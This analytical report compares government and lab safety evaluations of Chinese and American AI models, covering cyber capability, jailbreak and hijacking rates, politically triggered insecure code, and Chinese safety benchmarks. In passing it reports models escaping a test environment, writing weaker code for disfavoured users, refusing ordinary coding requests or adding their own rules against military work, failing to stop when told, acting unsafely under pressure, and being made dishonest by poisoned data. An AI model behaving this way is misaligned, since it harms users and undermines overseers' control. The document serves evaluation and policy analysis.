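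GLM-5.2 also resisted public jailbreaks fairly well. CAISI made 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. A year-old DeepSeek model, R1-0528, had complied with 94% of requests in an earlier CAISI test, which used a different set of requests.

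GLM-5.2 was much less likely to refuse when the harmful purpose was less obvious. CAISI asked it to build software exploits in ten tasks that had no openly malicious story, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

These results don't support a simple ranking by country. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack and jailbreak than its Chinese open-weight rivals. The former State Department official wrote in August that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak", which describes GLM-5.2 fairly on exploit building but poorly on resistance to hijacking.

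CAISI also warned that all of this measures only resistance to cleverly worded requests, not to tampering with the weights.

### Britain measures open against closed

CAISI plots American and Chinese models on separate lines in its charts. UK AISI evaluated two of the same models in July 2026 but grouped models as open or closed instead. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

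The estimate is based on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. The second is a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. UK AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than a model that was not at the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

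UK AISI wanted to know how long defenders have to prepare between a closed model gaining a dangerous skill and an open-weight model matching it without enforceable limits. During that period, companies with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. The developer's nationality hardly matters here, because an American open-weight model would shorten the period as much as a Chinese one.

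### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the two governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to the former State Department official, it was the first time UK AISI had assessed a Chinese model on its own.

The agencies reported these results:

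| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% comes from the assessment's chart, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported it.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models tested earlier succeeded in six and seven of ten. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route its designers had deliberately included. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1%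 to about 45%.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The assessment does not include jailbreak or hijacking tests like those CAISI had run on GLM-5.2.

The agencies called the assessment preliminary and said that K3's "hosting setup" had limited them to a few tests. The weights were not yet public, so the agencies presumably used a hosted service, but they do not say whose. If it was Moonshot's, the company could in principle have watched the test. UK AISI had planned to test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights came out, but had listed no such results on its blog by late October.

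### Timing and notice

Four days before the weights were due, Moonshot could still have changed K3 for everyone who would later download it. Four days was probably too little time to retrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but enough to postpone the release. Moonshot went ahead and, according to TechInformed, published the weights under its own licence.

The assessment does not mention any notice to Moonshot, and CAISI's published accounts of its earlier tests do not mention warning DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Moonshot is not known to have replied to the assessment. In August, other researchers reported that K3 had broken out of a testing environment, and Moonshot did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*.

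Notifying the developer matters less for some of these findings than for others. Testers have little reason to keep a low benchmark score secret until the developer responds, because nobody could exploit it. A model that helps to build exploits without objection is a safety problem that its developer can address before releasing the weights. Testers who find this in a hosted model could tell the developer immediately and still publish in time to warn potential users before the release.

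In August 2026, Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). There is no sign that CAISI or UK AISI asked for the delay.

The delay does not seem to have been enough. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They said the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, and found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits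 by itself. Only two months earlier, the joint assessment had found that K3 could not take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks.

### How fair are the comparisons?

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report states which protections were active in each test. To measure capability, CAISI used versions of the American models without their usual filters, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. To measure safeguards, it used the public versions, with filters. It ran the Chinese models without added filters throughout, as a company hosting the weights itself might.

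This is reasonable as long as readers keep the two questions apart. The K3 assessment makes that difficult because its headline comparison covers only capability. The American models reached step 28.5 with their outer filters switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. K3 reached step 17 with whatever safeguards Moonshot had given it. For a criminal without special access, the difference between what K3 and the American models will do is likely to be smaller than the published gap, and K3 may even do more.

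The safeguard comparisons have the opposite problem, because they compare Chinese models run without a developer's filters to American services that include them. CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese models through their developers' services could give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". Testing the weights directly still makes sense for an American company that plans to run them itself.

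Government testers may also underestimate open models. UK AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what they can do, because it did not look for the settings or instructions that would make them perform best. CAISI used a special instruction from Z.ai in the mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it.

The limit on how much text a model may process in one attempt is another difficulty, since UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes a model's measured capability. Attempts with the same limit can also differ widely in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the price of one Opus attempt would pay for about 71 with V4 Pro. Extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but otherwise they can matter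 because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The text of the K3 assessment also does not name the American models behind its averages. The best American score on ExploitBench was 57.2% in CAISI's own GLM-5.2 report, while the leading American models averaged 76% in the joint assessment. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24%. Newer American models may account for most of the difference between the American figures, but they cannot explain the change in GLM-5.2's score. The agencies should have said which models they used and whether they had altered the test.

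### The uses of the results in Washington

CAISI has two roles that are hard to combine. NIST describes it as the American AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Its instructions include assessing "adversary AI systems" and malign foreign influence. American developers can therefore treat CAISI as a partner, but Chinese developers have reason to see it as a rival government's assessor, even when its measurements are sound.

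Lutnick has encouraged that view. He said of the 2025 report that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's figures supported him on security and cyber tasks, but the models were nearly level on general knowledge. When the K3 assessment came out, he posted that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and credited American innovators. This matched the test results, but he did not mention that K3 had outperformed every earlier open-weight model or that anyone would soon be able to download it.

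Others in Washington have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same models. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks cited K3 six days before the assessment as evidence that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, and argued for light regulation. In November, two House committees cited NIST's finding on GLM-5.3 in a report that compared Chinese AI models to Huawei's telephone equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that one could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The committees wanted the government to find out where American companies were using Chinese models and to support American open-weight alternatives.

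The former State Department official would go further and use test results to justify restrictions on Chinese models. The official argues that published evidence would help the restrictions survive in court, and that joint tests with allies would make them harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. Basing restrictions on evidence is sensible, but using test results this way would give Chinese developers a reason not to cooperate, since anything they tell the testers could help exclude them from the American market.

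Political control can also affect what CAISI publishes. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked about reports that CAISI had been prevented from releasing some assessments. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days, and had stopped publishing results on censorship. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain no censorship results, although the Action Plan calls for them. The former official's claim that alignment with the Party has increased "with every new Chinese model" is therefore hard to check. In CAISI's last published censorship results, K2 Thinking was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and less censored in English.

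None of this shows that CAISI altered a measurement to suit its superiors. Its finding that V4 Pro was cheap and its praise for GLM-5.2's robustness suggest it did not. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and, like CAISI, found it roughly four months behind on cyber tasks. The greater risk is selective publication, which outsiders can't detect by checking the published reports.

### Chinese responses

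Chinese officials have said more about how Moonshot built K3 than about how the US and UK governments tested it. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a ministry statement rejecting American accusations that Moonshot copied capabilities from American models. The statement was China's first direct official response to those accusations, but it did not address the test results.

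State media prefer to measure the gap in performance rather than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at about 3%, the smallest on record. This is compatible with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro, because two models can score within a few points of each other on a test even if the weaker one came out many months later. CAISI's tables include several such cases.

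The most pointed Chinese criticism concerns the purpose of testing. In a report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, covering risks such as jailbreaks and hijacking. The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated the report and added a critical introduction, published on Huxiu as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The introduction, which does not dispute any particular test result, calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and argues that American hawks use such "security threats" to lobby for suppressing China.

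CAISI and UK AISI needed a week for a preliminary look at K3, using only a few tests. A 72-hour limit would force them to rely on even fewer and leave them almost no time to warn the developer about a weakness before publishing it.

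## Tests for weaker code when the user is politically disfavoured

Three companies have tested whether Chinese models write less secure code for users the Chinese government dislikes. The user would be the likely victim and might never notice, because a program with a security hole usually runs normally.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

The first detailed report was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike's researchers ran the full R1 weights themselves, so none of DeepSeek's filters could affect the answers. They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of an instruction saying whom the code was for. Some versions named an ordinary customer, such as a healthcare provider. Others added a place or group, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. They sent every combination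 five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second language model graded the security of each program, with 91% accuracy on 85 programs that a human had also graded.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was named and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always carried out such requests.

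CrowdStrike put the same requests to other models and describes two of them without naming them. Both are open models from Western companies, one with 70 billion parameters and the other with 120 billion. CrowdStrike charts how often they wrote vulnerable code when the request had no political content, but gives no figures for requests with political content, so the published account lacks the most important comparison. It also gives R1's changed rate for only one of more than a hundred customers.

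That makes it hard to rule out chance. Each customer description produced 250 programs (50 tasks, five tries each). If the baseline also used 250, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so 120 comparisons would be expected to produce three or four such gaps even if the customer description had no effect on R1's code. CrowdStrike says that several descriptions had statistically significant effects and names Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, a group unlikely to appear together by chance. A full table of results would settle whether chance explains the gaps.

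The grader's mistakes are less of a worry. If the grader errs equally often with and without the political phrase, its mistakes shrink the measured gap. They could create a gap only if the phrase itself made the grader harsher.

*gersonkroiz's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a group's failed attempt to replicate the result. The group tried two of CrowdStrike's political phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. They warn that CrowdStrike left out many details of the design and that they have no security background. With only 100 programs per condition, a simple comparison of how many were vulnerable would miss a real rise from 19% to 27.2% about seven times in ten. A reliable replication would need roughly 400 per condition.

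### Qwen3-Coder and the defence contractors

The October 2026 study came from Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how Hirundo asked a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service over and over. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the customer changed:

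- nobody in particular, or a local football fan club (380 apps)
- a US defence contractor (190)
- a Chinese defence contractor (190)
- a Hong Kong democracy group (190)

Hirundo built another 210 apps with an added instruction to write secure code, for the US contractor and the two neutral customers.

It then attacked the running apps with BaxBench, a public set of ready-made exploits. This is a better measure than a language model's assessment, since an attack either works or doesn't. According to SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, BaxBench broke into 1,144 of 1,840 apps, while an automated code scanner flagged only two.

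Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one. Nearly 47% of the Hong Kong group's apps let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about 37% of those for neutral customers. Even with a request for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps could still be hacked, compared with 59% of those for neutral customers.

Each of these three gaps would arise by chance only about one time in 40 or 50. They come from separate sets of apps, so together they would be quite strong evidence if Hirundo had planned exactly these comparisons. But four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow twelve comparisons, even without counting the security instruction, and each headline result uses a different pairing. Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, according to *Measurements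 of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. The study doesn't show how common such gaps are in other work.

### A 50% rise that is smaller than a 19% rise

CrowdStrike reports that R1's vulnerability rate rose by "almost 50%", and Hirundo reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app. The rise for R1 sounds more than twice as large.

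About 19% of R1's programs are vulnerable when no customer is named, compared with about 27.2% for the Tibetan control system. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounded up generously. About 59% of Qwen3-Coder's apps are hackable for the Chinese contractor and 70% for the American one. This 11-point rise is larger than R1's, but it is only 19% in relative terms because the starting rate is higher.

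| Model and comparison | Rates | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Tibetan control system against no customer | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder: US against Chinese contractor, hackable | 70% and 59% | 11 | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder: Hong Kong group against neutral, leaks | 47% and 37% | 10 | 28% |
| Qwen3-Coder: US contractor against neutral, security requested | 74% and 59% | 15 | 27% |

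(Hirundo's relative rises differ slightly from what the rounded rates give.)

A relative rise measures how strongly the customer's name is associated with the flaw, but someone about to use the code needs the absolute rates. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even in its best case, Qwen3-Coder failed more than half the time, so anyone planning to use its output would need other checks. That includes the Chinese contractor, for whom the failure rate was 59%.

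Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, a May 2026 study of five models, found that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the code was for a US federal agency. Two of the other three Chinese models got worse by 20% or less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 stayed flat, and the one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not show the problem either. The study charts these results only as percentage changes, which, like CAISI's 12-fold hijacking ratio, are hard to use without the underlying rates. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 because the models refused so often.

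### Sabotage, side effect or sensitivity to context

Three explanations could account for these gaps, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model to sabotage certain customers | Working code with exploitable flaws, mostly for targets worth spying on | The training data, and signs of the same flaw recurring in the same form |
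| Political training had a side effect | Weaker code for groups the model has learned to treat as bad, even if they are worthless as targets | The same model before and after its political training |
| Any unusual or sensitive customer lowers the quality | Weaker code for sensitive customers with no link to China, and from American models too | Equally sensitive customers from other countries, and American models with the countries swapped |

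CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Its examples support that view, because a saboteur would want the program to work and the flaw to stay hidden. R1's code for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid in the programming language requested, and its web app for a Uyghur organisation had no working login, so anyone could open the administrator's page. A saboteur would also be unlikely to make R1 refuse nearly half of the requests to write code for Falun Gong.

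The flaws in Qwen3-Coder's apps are less conspicuous. The apps typically checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user, a common mistake that also appeared in over a third of the neutral apps. Someone could sabotage code by making an ordinary mistake more frequent, since each instance would look innocent, but an accident would look the same. Booz Allen found no backdoors (hidden ways in) in any of the code it examined, but that does not rule out this subtler kind of tampering.

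CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow matter changes its behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model trained to follow these rules might come to associate the word "Uyghurs" with something bad and then behave badly when the word appears. Such spillover seems to happen in ordinary text. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2025 study that found Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism.

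This explains the results for Tibet and Hong Kong better than those for the US defence contractor, a subject Chinese censors don't forbid. Kimi K2.5 also fits the explanation poorly. Booz Allen found that it refused politically sensitive requests about as often as the other models, yet its code got no worse for the US government. Political training may contribute to weaker code, but evidently doesn't always cause it.

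Some of the evidence suggests that the kind of work, rather than the user's identity, leads to weaker code. When Booz Allen asked the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software, the model's written reasoning included a rule against helping with any military system, but the model still wrote the code, with more errors than usual. A rule like this could lead to worse code for any defence contractor. It can't explain the whole gap in Hirundo's study, because the Chinese customer was also a defence contractor.

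The most useful missing experiment is to give American models the same task with the countries swapped. If an American model wrote weaker code for the Chinese contractor than for the US one, that would suggest that models pick up a preference for their own side from ordinary training, without direction from the Communist Party. If its code was equally weak for both contractors but better for the football club, the military setting would be the more likely cause. If the customer made no difference to several American models' code but Qwen3-Coder's gap was replicated, the cause would be something particular to the Chinese model, though it could still be either sabotage or a side effect.

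Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Booz Allen's list of customers included a Chinese government agency, but its main chart shows only the effect of a US one. Both CrowdStrike and Booz Allen included the Islamic State, a customer that American models have good reason to treat as suspect. If American models write worse code for the Islamic State, they are doing what R1 does to Falun Gong, but to a different disfavoured group. CrowdStrike has not published that result, and Hirundo tested no American model.

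Booz Allen tried a different kind of swap, pairing requests for US government tools aimed at China with identical requests aimed at Russia. It reports that every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases", but its own chart of refusals of the China-related requests shows no rate above 80%. Booz Allen also says the pattern held for "all five vendors", which would include Anthropic.

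### Removing the politics

Hirundo tested the side-effect explanation more directly by altering Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Communist Party, then repeating the test. According to SecurityLab, Hirundo says it used no programming tasks or customer descriptions from the experiment for this change. By Hirundo's own measure, the share of political answers containing censorship, propaganda or bias fell from 46.6% to 4%. In the repeated test, 56% of the apps for the US contractor and 55% of those for the Chinese one were hackable.

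Luria says this "proves the vulnerability is in the weights". CrowdStrike had already shown that by running the bare weights with no filter. Hirundo's experiment adds some evidence that the political training is responsible, but that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the edit made apps safer for neutral customers too. Their leaks fell from about 37% to 30%, and in the tests where Hirundo asked for secure code, their hackable apps fell from 59% to 48%. Those requests involved no political customer, so the edit must have changed more than a political bias. To link the gap to the political training, Hirundo would need to make an equally large edit on an unrelated subject and show that the gap survives it. The edited model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral customers, which Hirundo attributes to the type of organisation rather than the country.

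An easier test would compare models that censor to different degrees. Hirundo found that Qwen3.6, another Alibaba model, gave censored or Party-aligned answers 89.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate for Qwen3-Coder on the same political questions. If political training causes the weak code, the gap in code quality should generally be wider in Qwen3.6.

### What the developers heard, and what the public heard

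CrowdStrike does not mention telling DeepSeek about its findings. OODA Loop's *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors* records that CrowdStrike gave them exclusively to *The Washington Post*. The newspaper reported them in September 2025, two months before CrowdStrike published its method. There is no sign that Hirundo warned Alibaba either. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no response from the Qwen team and no independent replication, although SecurityLab reported that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions.

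There was no more reason to keep these findings secret than to hide a low benchmark score, and users benefit from knowing that they should test the code. But the developers hold the training data, which is the best evidence of whether anyone intended the effect, and asking them for an explanation before publishing would have taken little effort. Documents about the training might show whether the effect was intended, though a denial alone would not.

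Some coverage went well beyond the research. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* presented the largest relative increase as a general rate and described DeepSeek as "weaponizing" regulatory compliance. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* repeated CrowdStrike's phrase "intrinsic kill switch". CrowdStrike meant that R1 sometimes planned an answer and then refused at the last moment, but to most readers the phrase suggests a way to disable a program remotely.

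Some of the exaggeration came from the researchers' own companies. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Cyber Daily that users of such a model were relying on a "Loyal Language Model", which implies a purpose that the written report describes as unlikely. Luria's title refers to "Chinese AI" based on one model and one task, and the text compares the behaviour to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Hirundo's appendix acknowledges that the study cannot establish whether anyone introduced the gap on purpose. The news headline was more careful than the company's. In *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, Arghire (2026) attributed the result to a single model and named the customer.

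## Chinese research teams test American models

Chinese testers usually run a dozen or more models from both countries through the same tests and publish the results side by side, so readers can check whether the testers favored Chinese developers. They mostly did not. Anthropic's Claude models had the best results in two large Beijing studies, one of jailbreaks and one of unsafe agents, and a DeepSeek model had the worst result in the jailbreak study.

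It is less clear how these teams gained access to models that American companies don't sell in China, or whether they told those companies what they found.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk evaluation of 18 models, of which nine were American, eight Chinese and one French. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication (an agent copying itself to another machine without help) and collusion between agents.

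The laboratory's method uses two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the release. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

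No model crossed a red line, and all stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it did not assign zones for collusion. Newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion.

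These zones are too coarse to rank the two countries, since two models in the same zone can differ greatly. They also describe dangerous abilities and tendencies more than resistance to jailbreaks, so they aren't comparable with Cisco's or CAISI's attack success rates.

The laboratory, a Chinese state-backed institute, ran some of its tests of American models with Inspect, a free testing toolkit written by UK AISI, a British government body.

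In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published a later edition under the same title, testing eight Chinese models and five American ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They updated five of the seven risk areas, leaving out biological and chemical weapons and collusion. In hacking exercises, the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they seldom recovered from their own errors. By July, however, American models and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed UK AISI's long network attack test.

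The later edition also proposes defences, including a training method that reduced by up to 62% how far persuasion shifted a model's opinions, without harming its general abilities. Liu and colleagues found that replacing as little as 1 to 5% of a model's training data with flawed examples could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. American developers could use both results.

### ForesightSafety Bench

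The most detailed Chinese figures on jailbreaks come from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, though not every test covered every model. In the main jailbreak test, the researchers sent harmful requests directly, then repeated them using five known jailbreak methods.

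The published percentages imply 300 requests, and so 1,500 jailbreak attempts per model. If so, Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate of 0.07% means it complied once.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in five of the tests.

| Model | Harmful requests, direct | Harmful requests, with jailbreaks | Science requests, with jailbreaks | Dangerous robot instructions | Deception and manipulation |
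|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.6 | 69.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 | 1.7 | 20.4 | 11.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 33.1 | 51.8 | 12.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 4.3 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | – | 9.0 | 40.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.7 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 50.5 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 21.8 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
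| DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 55.3 | 65.5 | 60.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest model to jailbreak and DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale the easiest. In the main jailbreak test, where lower scores are better, the eight American models averaged 9.4% and the ten Chinese models 10.9%, with medians of 2.7% and 6.7%. The American models did somewhat better, but the result depends a lot on which models were included. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 30.5%, the American average would have been about 2%.

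Rates often differed more between versions of the same model than between countries. Google's rate fell from 33.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and Moonshot's fell from 18% for Kimi K2 to 0.7% for K2.5. Meta's rose from 4.3% for Llama 3.3 to 30.5% for Llama 4 Maverick.

DeepSeek's rate rose from 9.6% for V3.2 to 45.3% for V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between ability and safety. The increase resembles the gap DeepSeek's own researchers had found between V3 and R1. But newer versions of Gemini and Kimi were safer, so any trade-off is avoidable.

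The models ranked very differently in the robot-control test than in the jailbreak tests. The robot-control test had 3,403 scenarios containing dangerous instructions. GPT-5.2 carried out 9% of the instructions and Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 69.4%, the highest rate of all 22 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the three safest, although it was one of the easiest to jailbreak.

### How far to trust the figures

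Some of the results are odd. When asked science questions directly, the 13 models gave unsafe answers 23% to 29% of the time, but with jailbreaks their rates ranged from 1.6% to 55.3%. Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can act as accidental jailbreaks. A simpler explanation is that about a quarter of the questions were harmless enough for any model to answer, or that the language model used as a judge marked harmless answers as unsafe. Either would also explain why every model had a rate above 50% on pharmacy questions.

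Some models also gave unsafe answers less often to jailbreak attempts than to direct requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 2% for direct requests in the main test and 0.27% for jailbreak attempts. Tong and colleagues credit the Claude models with a "hard defence" that stays consistent throughout an answer, rather than a "soft" one that mostly screens the user's input. But screening could produce the same pattern, as DeepSeek's filter did for R1.

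The rates are also averages over five jailbreak methods, and an attacker would use the one that works best. Kimi K2.5's 0.7% therefore doesn't conflict with the 99.4% that FAR.AI reached on Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro. Off-the-shelf jailbreaks can identify weak models, but a low success rate is poor evidence that a model is robust.

The most extreme results came from a test of whether agents stop when told to. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale failed 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of the time. The published table lists failure rates of 0.09% for Kimi K2.5 and 0.11% for Qwen3-Max. Every other entry in that column is a whole number, so the true figures are probably 9% and 11%, which would still put these two Chinese models among the better performers.

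### Agents under pressure

Some of the same researchers followed up in June 2026 with a test of how agents behave during office-style work. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) ran six American and six Chinese models twice through each of 1,072 simulated situations built for the study. In one, an agent handling building permits closed a permit when the user pressed it to meet a deadline, even though it could see that a fire inspection was still outstanding.

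Jia and colleagues define "attack success rate" as the share of all episodes in which the agent did something unsafe. The rate averaged 47.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the next-lowest rate. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at over 80%, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both exceeded 70%. Open and closed models appeared at both ends of the ranking, so openness alone could not explain the results.

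Reminding agents of their limits generally reduced unsafe behaviour, though less so when misleading information or a long task caused it. But in February, Liu and colleagues found that such reminders gave only superficial protection against bad habits that agents pick up as they work.

This Chinese study relied heavily on American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped write the situations, played the user who applied pressure and served as the main judge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 checked the quality of the situations. Jia and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's judgments by using three more judges, one of them DeepSeek V3.2, and most pairs of judges agreed more than 85% of the time. A pro-Chinese judge is therefore unlikely to have decided the ranking. The study provides little evidence about OpenAI's best models, because the only OpenAI model it tested was GPT-4o mini, which is small and fairly old.

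### Did Chinese testers favour Chinese models?

Other Chinese evaluations also gave American models high marks. In January 2026, a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai published a safety report on models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The team (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) found GPT-5.2 the most consistently safe. All the models did much worse under attack than on standard tests.

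Concordia AI, the Beijing group that later assessed V4 Pro for DeepSeek, tracks models from 15 developers. Its first quarterly report, summarized in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, covers the third quarter of 2025. In a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Their scores on Concordia AI's overall risk index also stayed low. DeepSeek's and Qwen's risk scores rose and then fell in most areas, while Grok's rose sharply for loss of control.

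Concordia AI has commercial and professional reasons to favour Chinese developers. DeepSeek has been a client, and three Z.ai employees contributed to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* alongside five people from Concordia AI. However, the rankings in Concordia AI's 2025 report show no sign of favouritism.

The clearest hint of favouritism is Tong and colleagues' statement in *ForesightSafety Bench* that the DeepSeek and GPT series rank alongside or closely behind Claude for overall safety. In their main jailbreak test, DeepSeek V3.2 came 13th of 18 and V3.2-Speciale came last. The statement isn't necessarily wrong, because the overall ranking combines 20 areas, but someone who read only the summary would get a flattering picture of DeepSeek. The accompanying tables correct that impression, and the text describes V3.2-Speciale's weaknesses at length.

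Testers can also favour a side by what they choose to measure. *ForesightSafety Bench* includes distortions of history and politics among its categories of misinformation but does not score them separately, so it offers no Chinese counterpart to CAISI's censorship results.

### Reaching models that are not sold in China

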